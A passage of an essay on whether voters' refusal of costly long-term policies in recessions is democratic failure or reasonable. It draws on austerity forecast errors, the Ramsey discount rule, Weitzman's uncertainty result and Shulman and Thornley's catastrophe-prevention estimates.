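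A body can also survive a recession without influencing what the government does during it. A finance minister can learn from an impact statement what cancelling a flood barrier now will cost the country in 2060, but the statement doesn't provide money or win back votes. Voters wouldn't necessarily trust the policy more either, because Jacobs and Matthews found that independent officials did little to make people willing to pay. Dedicated funds did more, but a government short of money can raid them, as France did with its pension reserve.

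A chamber with a veto could stop a government from cutting investment to get through a bad year. But if its members thought their duty was to keep debt down, it might also stop the government from borrowing to keep people in work. Any party that promised relief could easily campaign against the chamber.

Caney instead suggests dealing with the conditions that make people short-sighted. He argues that people with low pay and high bills understandably concentrate on the short term, as do people who don't know what will happen to them. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, who thought that in unsettled times "the present grows large". On this view, a government that wants voters to accept a carbon price in a recession should first make sure that people who lose their jobs don't also lose their homes, and should put most of the cost on those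 who can afford it. Caney criticises France's fuel tax for doing the opposite.

This fits the earlier example of the patient household that refuses a good investment only because it is short of cash this year. The approach is untested in the evidence reviewed here, because none of the experiments on voters compared people with and without a secure income. It is also expensive, and it costs the most when tax revenue is lowest. But unemployment benefits have one practical advantage over a commissioner for the future, because under existing law they start paying out when a recession arrives, without anyone having to persuade parliament to think ahead.

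## Or is it democracy working as it should?

Someone who votes against a carbon price in a recession may be right to do so. They may be unable to afford it, or have good reason to doubt the promised benefits. Defenders of democracy answer the charge of short-termism with four arguments, based on consent, fairness, prudence and error correction. Together, these arguments justify many refusals to adopt costly long-term policies, though each has a limit.

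### The right to say no

A policy investment takes money from people alive now, and in a democracy those people decide what their taxes are for. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 thought it "axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of the individuals" who currently belong to it. On this view, a government that makes unwilling voters pay for benefits in 2080 is misusing its power, however good the investment is.

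Some economists go further and argue that governments should discount the future at the market interest rate, because that rate shows the return people want for giving up money now. On this view, if savers demand 5 percent, the state shouldn't tax them for a project that returns 3 percent. Critics in Greaves's survey reply that this misunderstands democracy. They argue that voters can change their minds after hearing arguments about what they owe the future, while a bond price only reflects what they did with their own savings before they heard those arguments.

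Arthur Pigou wrote in 1932 that government was "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". But even if one accepts Marglin's view of whom a government serves, the argument from consent has a limit. People can give up a benefit for themselves, but they can't consent to harm on someone else's behalf. A town that votes against its own flood barrier mostly accepts a risk to itself, while a country that votes against a carbon price keeps adding to a problem for people abroad and future people, whose claims don't depend on whether they can vote.

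Consent also requires that somebody asked. A voter who has never heard of the budget for disaster preparedness hasn't refused to pay for it.

### People the downturn has already hurt

Most people keep their jobs in a recession, but a minority lose a great deal. Equitable Growth's *What is austerity and how does it affect the broader U.S. economy?* (2025) reports that workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs, including those caused by public spending cuts, earn 15 to 25 percent less for up to 15 years. The losses are worse in downturns and for women and older workers. A worker on £30,000 who earns 20 percent less for 15 years loses £6,000 a year, or £90,000 in total. If a government tells voters that its budget cuts will cost the average household £300 a year, this worker can fairly object that the average leaves out nearly all of their loss.

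Budget cuts seem to widen inequality. *Macroeconomic and distributional effects of fiscal consolidation measures in EU countries* finds that, in 12 European Union countries, a consolidation worth 1 percent of GDP raises the Gini index, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 100, by about 0.2 points after three years. The increase is small and may fade within five years, but it makes inequality worse when economic times are already bad.

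One reply is that the government can share out the cost more fairly, and voters who object only to the unfairness should then accept the policy. According to Social Europe, IMF research finds that progressive taxes, which fall mainly on well-off households, do much less economic damage than cuts to public investment.

Refusing to adopt a costly long-term policy can also be unfair. Greaves points out that the cost of limiting climate change would fall mainly on the richest people alive today, while the benefits would go disproportionately to poor people, both now and in the future. Fairness might then require a rich country to adopt a carbon price even in a recession, provided it protects its own unemployed from the cost.

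### Reasons to doubt the promise

In the American trust experiments, people seemed to discount distant benefits largely because they doubted that government would deliver them. Such doubt is often sensible. Burgess and colleagues list several reasons why official growth forecasts tend to be too high, including political pressure on forecasters and the assumption that a weak economy will return to normal, which it often doesn't. Promises that governments make in a slump are therefore especially likely to depend on a recovery that turns out weaker than forecast. Voters who remember earlier promises of this kind, or know what happened to the French pension reserve fund, have good reason to be cautious about new ones.

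But the same doubt also counts against waiting. A promise to pay for the policy once the economy recovers depends on the same optimistic forecasts. If growth is lower than the government predicts, future taxpayers will have less money to deal with whatever today's voters put off. A consistent sceptic should expect less from the policy but also worry more about leaving the problem to others.

Distrust can also give voters a reason to demand safeguards, such as a dedicated fund, instead of rejecting the policy. If they oppose a plan even with the safeguards they asked for, distrust is probably not their main reason.

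### Sacrifices that turned out to be mistaken

European austerity after the 2008 financial crisis is the best example of voters having good reason to resist a costly policy. In 2010, many European governments announced large budget cuts. Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, told a French newspaper that it was "an error to think that fiscal austerity is a threat to growth". Other economists expected the cuts to do more damage than usual, because interest rates were already near zero and central banks couldn't lower them much further to offset the cuts.

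In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and Daniel Leigh, of its research department, tested who was right by examining errors in the IMF's own forecasts. The forecasters knew about the planned cuts and had allowed for some damage. If they had allowed for the right amount, countries that planned big cuts should have missed their growth forecasts by no more than other countries did.

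In fact, the forecasters missed by much more. Across 26 European economies, output in 2010–11 was about 1 percent further below forecast for each 1 percent of GDP in planned deficit cuts. Blanchard and Leigh think the forecasters had assumed a loss of about 0.5 percent, so the true loss would be about 1.5 percent. On that estimate, a country that planned cuts of 3 percent of GDP would have expected to lose 1.5 percent of its output but lost about 4.5 percent. Unemployment also rose by about 0.6 percentage points more than forecast for each 1 percent of GDP in cuts.

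The result doesn't depend on a few extreme cases. The unexpected loss was still about 0.8 percent when Blanchard and Leigh left out either Germany and Greece, which had the two largest changes in policy, or the five countries that had IMF programmes. They found no such errors in forecasts from 1997 to 2008, so forecasters seem to have misjudged the effect of cuts in a crisis.

It is less clear how long the mistake lasted. A re-estimate published by VoxEU, using growth figures from October 2015, confirms the result for 2009–11 but finds no statistically significant effect in later years. Forecasters may have learned from their mistake, or cuts may have become less harmful. VoxEU also mentions OECD research, according to which the result was due to Greece and forecasters' main error was to expect the euro crisis to fade. Blanchard and Leigh's estimate without Greece weakens the objection about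 Greece but doesn't address the one about the euro crisis.

Newer evidence supports the view that the timing was bad. *Macroeconomic and distributional effects of fiscal consolidation measures in EU countries* compares consolidations in the weakest fifth of economic conditions with those at other times.

| Three years after a consolidation | In a recession | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 2.2% | 0.9% |
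| Improvement in the underlying budget balance, as a share of GDP | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Output lost for each 1% of GDP saved | 2.8% | 0.5% |

A government that cuts in a recession therefore loses more than twice as much output and gets less than half the improvement in its budget. Some of the damage may last for years. Martins (2025), in *Long‐run Effects of Austerity*, estimates that when austerity exceeds 3 percent of GDP, output is still more than 5.5 percent lower 15 years later. This estimate is less certain than the others because many other things can affect an economy over 15 years.

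Europeans who opposed the 2010 cuts were thus probably right that the timing was bad, and many experts were wrong. Blanchard and Leigh warn against concluding that governments should never cut deficits, since short-term growth is only one consideration. But insulating these decisions from voters would have removed one of the few pressures to stop the cuts.

In practice, elections corrected the mistake slowly. Voters in Ireland, Portugal and Spain replaced their governments in 2011, but the new governments kept cutting spending, partly because lenders and European rules left them little choice. Elections are also much better at correcting mistakes that do visible harm before the next vote, such as a budget cut that puts people out of work. Failing to build a flood barrier can be just as bad, but voters may not find out for thirty years.

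### What does the present owe a richer future?

The Ramsey rule, named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts numbers on the argument that richer future people have a weaker claim on our money. A report for the British finance ministry, HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes it as the conventional way to work out how much a government should discount the future:

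discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the yearly reduction in a benefit's weight just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. The last term, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1.5, an extra pound is worth only about 35p to someone who consumes twice as much. (The earlier example of the patient household used logarithmic utility, which is the case where η is 1 and the pound is worth 50p.)

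Suppose δ is 0.5 percent and η is 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, an extra pound becomes about 3 percent less valuable each year because people are richer. Adding δ gives a discount rate of 3.5 percent. In a fast recovery with growth of 4 percent, the rate is 6.5 percent. In a stagnating economy that grows by 0.5 percent, it is only 1.25 percent.

These differences affect whether a government should wait. Suppose a flood barrier for a town costs £100 million and prevents £5 million of damage a year, and the government can build it now or in three years. If it waits, it pays when people are richer, but the town is unprotected until then. The table gives both amounts in today's terms.

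| State of the economy | Discount rate | Gain from paying later | Damage while waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, with 4% growth to follow | 6.5% | £17.2m | £13.2m | Wait |
| Normal growth of 2% | 3.5% | £9.8m | £14.0m | Build now |
| Stagnation at 0.5% | 1.25% | £3.7m | £14.6m | Build now |

Waiting is therefore easier to defend in a recession than in stagnation. The case for waiting is also stronger for a carbon price or a payroll tax than for a barrier, because idle workers make building cheaper for society in a slump, an effect the table leaves out.

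The rule supports only a short delay, because a fast recovery lasts only a few years. At a constant discount rate of 3.5 percent, £100 of damage fifty years from now counts as £18 today. Raising the rate to 6.5 percent for the first three years lowers that only to £16. In permanent stagnation, when the rate is lower, the same damage counts as £54. A recession is therefore a weak reason to cancel a long-term project, and stagnation is a reason to invest more in the future, although governments then have the most trouble finding the money.

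### Objections to the rule

The value of δ is the most disputed part of the Ramsey rule. Many philosophers and economists think it should be zero, since a headache is equally bad in any year. Greaves notes that the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on climate change almost entirely because Stern used a discount rate of 1.4 percent and Nordhaus used 5 percent. £100 of damage a century from now counts as £25 today at Stern's rate and less than £1 at Nordhaus's.

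A δ of zero can also mean that people today should save a great deal. Greaves reports a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow that, under plausible-looking conditions, they would have to save over two-thirds of their income. Voters who refused would be protecting themselves from an extreme sacrifice for people who will be richer anyway. But the required saving also depends on the other numbers, and a higher η lowers it.

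The rule also treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. A well-off British taxpayer might pay for a policy that mostly helps a farmer in Bangladesh in 2060, who could still be poorer than the taxpayer is now. The relevant g is then negative, and the discount rate may be too. By contrast, a sacrifice by someone who has just lost their job should count for more than the average suggests.

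Average consumption can also grow while people lose particular things. People in 2080 may be richer overall and have better phones, but live through hotter summers. If so, they might value a cooler summer more than we do, and it would be a mistake to discount it at the ordinary rate.

Finally, nobody in a slump knows whether a recovery or a long stagnation will follow. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's finding that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible value as the time horizon lengthens. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 3.5 or 1.25 percent. Damage of £100 in fifty years is then worth either £18 or £54 today. The average is £36, which is what a single rate of about 2.1 percent would give. For damage in two hundred years, the equivalent rate is about 1.6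 percent. A government that isn't sure whether growth will return should therefore give the distant future more weight than its average growth forecast would imply.

Despite these disputes, experts' answers are fairly close. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked both groups for the right discount rate over more than a century. A rate of 2 percent was acceptable to 77 percent of the economists. Only 11 philosophers answered that question, and 10 of them found 2 percent acceptable. Philosophers were generally reluctant to reduce the problem to a formula. Their median δ was lower than the economists' and their median η was higher, differences that roughly cancelled out. With growth of just 0.5 percent, both groups' medians imply a rate of 1 percent or less.

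### How much would citizens willingly pay?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley ask what people alive today would pay to protect themselves from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. This avoids arguing about what we owe future people. They propose a ten-year American programme that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

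They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying.
2. Reducing the risk by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

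About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the programme is worth its cost even if we ignore the benefits to future generations. The 7 percent discount rate is also higher than the rate for a fast recovery in the flood barrier example. People's willingness to pay for their own safety would have to fall by about 23 percent before the programme was no longer worth its cost, and incomes fall by much less than that in an ordinary recession.

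The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point figure, a judgment that nobody can check. The programme as a whole could also be worth its cost even if some of its parts are not. A smaller country would get less for its money. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so the same programme would be worth about $130 billion to it, much less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost.

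If these estimates are even roughly right, the United States is failing voters alive today by a standard it already applies to road safety. It spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. In 2022, with inflation high, a bill that had included $2.7 billion to prevent pandemics became the Inflation Reduction Act, which left that money out. This is hard to defend as respect for what voters want, because the estimated benefit is based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

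Yet Shulman and Thornley also give defenders of democracy one of their best arguments. Some people think human extinction would be terrible mainly because an enormous number of future people would never exist. A government that acted on this view would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, even if the colonies reduced the risk of extinction only slightly. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place. They also think there are clear moral objections to forcing it on people.

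Many good policies were once impossible to pass, so a policy that voters would reject doesn't necessarily wrong them. The objection that it does is strongest when the burden is heavy and far exceeds what people would willingly pay, and much weaker when the cost is modest, even if voters dislike it.

Shulman and Thornley would also let governments spend as much as citizens are willing to pay to help other people. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Someone might refuse to give the $5 alone but agree to a tax that everyone pays, so private donations are a poor guide to the right amount. Willingness to pay has its own fairness problem, though, because people who have just lost their income can't offer much.

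### Two tests

Two questions help distinguish a failure of democracy from a reasonable refusal. Would informed voters still refuse if the costs were fairly shared? And are the people harmed by the refusal the same people who refused?

The first test is hard to apply because the answer depends on how people are informed. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The prompt arguably helped people think, but in the last version they had to assume something that nobody knows.

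Citizens' assemblies come closer to a fair test. After the yellow vest protests, France asked 150 randomly chosen citizens to find socially just ways to cut emissions. They spent months hearing from experts and made 149 proposals, some of them costly, but they didn't propose bringing back the carbon tax increase. This suggests that the protesters didn't object to the tax only out of ignorance or a general unwillingness to pay for climate policy.

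The table applies both tests to four refusals. The answers are judgments, and people could reasonably dispute them.

| What people refused or neglected | Would informed voters still refuse a fair version? | Does the harm fall on those who refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid budget cuts in Europe, 2010–11 | Probably, until the economy recovered | Mostly |
| A higher pension age in France | Unclear, since many objected to who was paying | Partly, but younger workers pay more later |
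| Canada's consumer carbon charge | Perhaps, since telling people about the rebate didn't raise support | Mostly not |
| Spending to prevent catastrophes | Probably not | Partly, along with everyone else |

The European case looks most like democracy working as it should, and neglect of catastrophes looks most like a failure. Canada's carbon charge is harder to judge because the tests may give different answers. The rebate makes it hard to blame opposition to the charge on unfair costs. If Canadians understood the policy and still didn't want it, neither better information nor a fairer tax would have saved it. Whether the government should then have kept the charge depends on whether one agrees with Marglin or Pigou.
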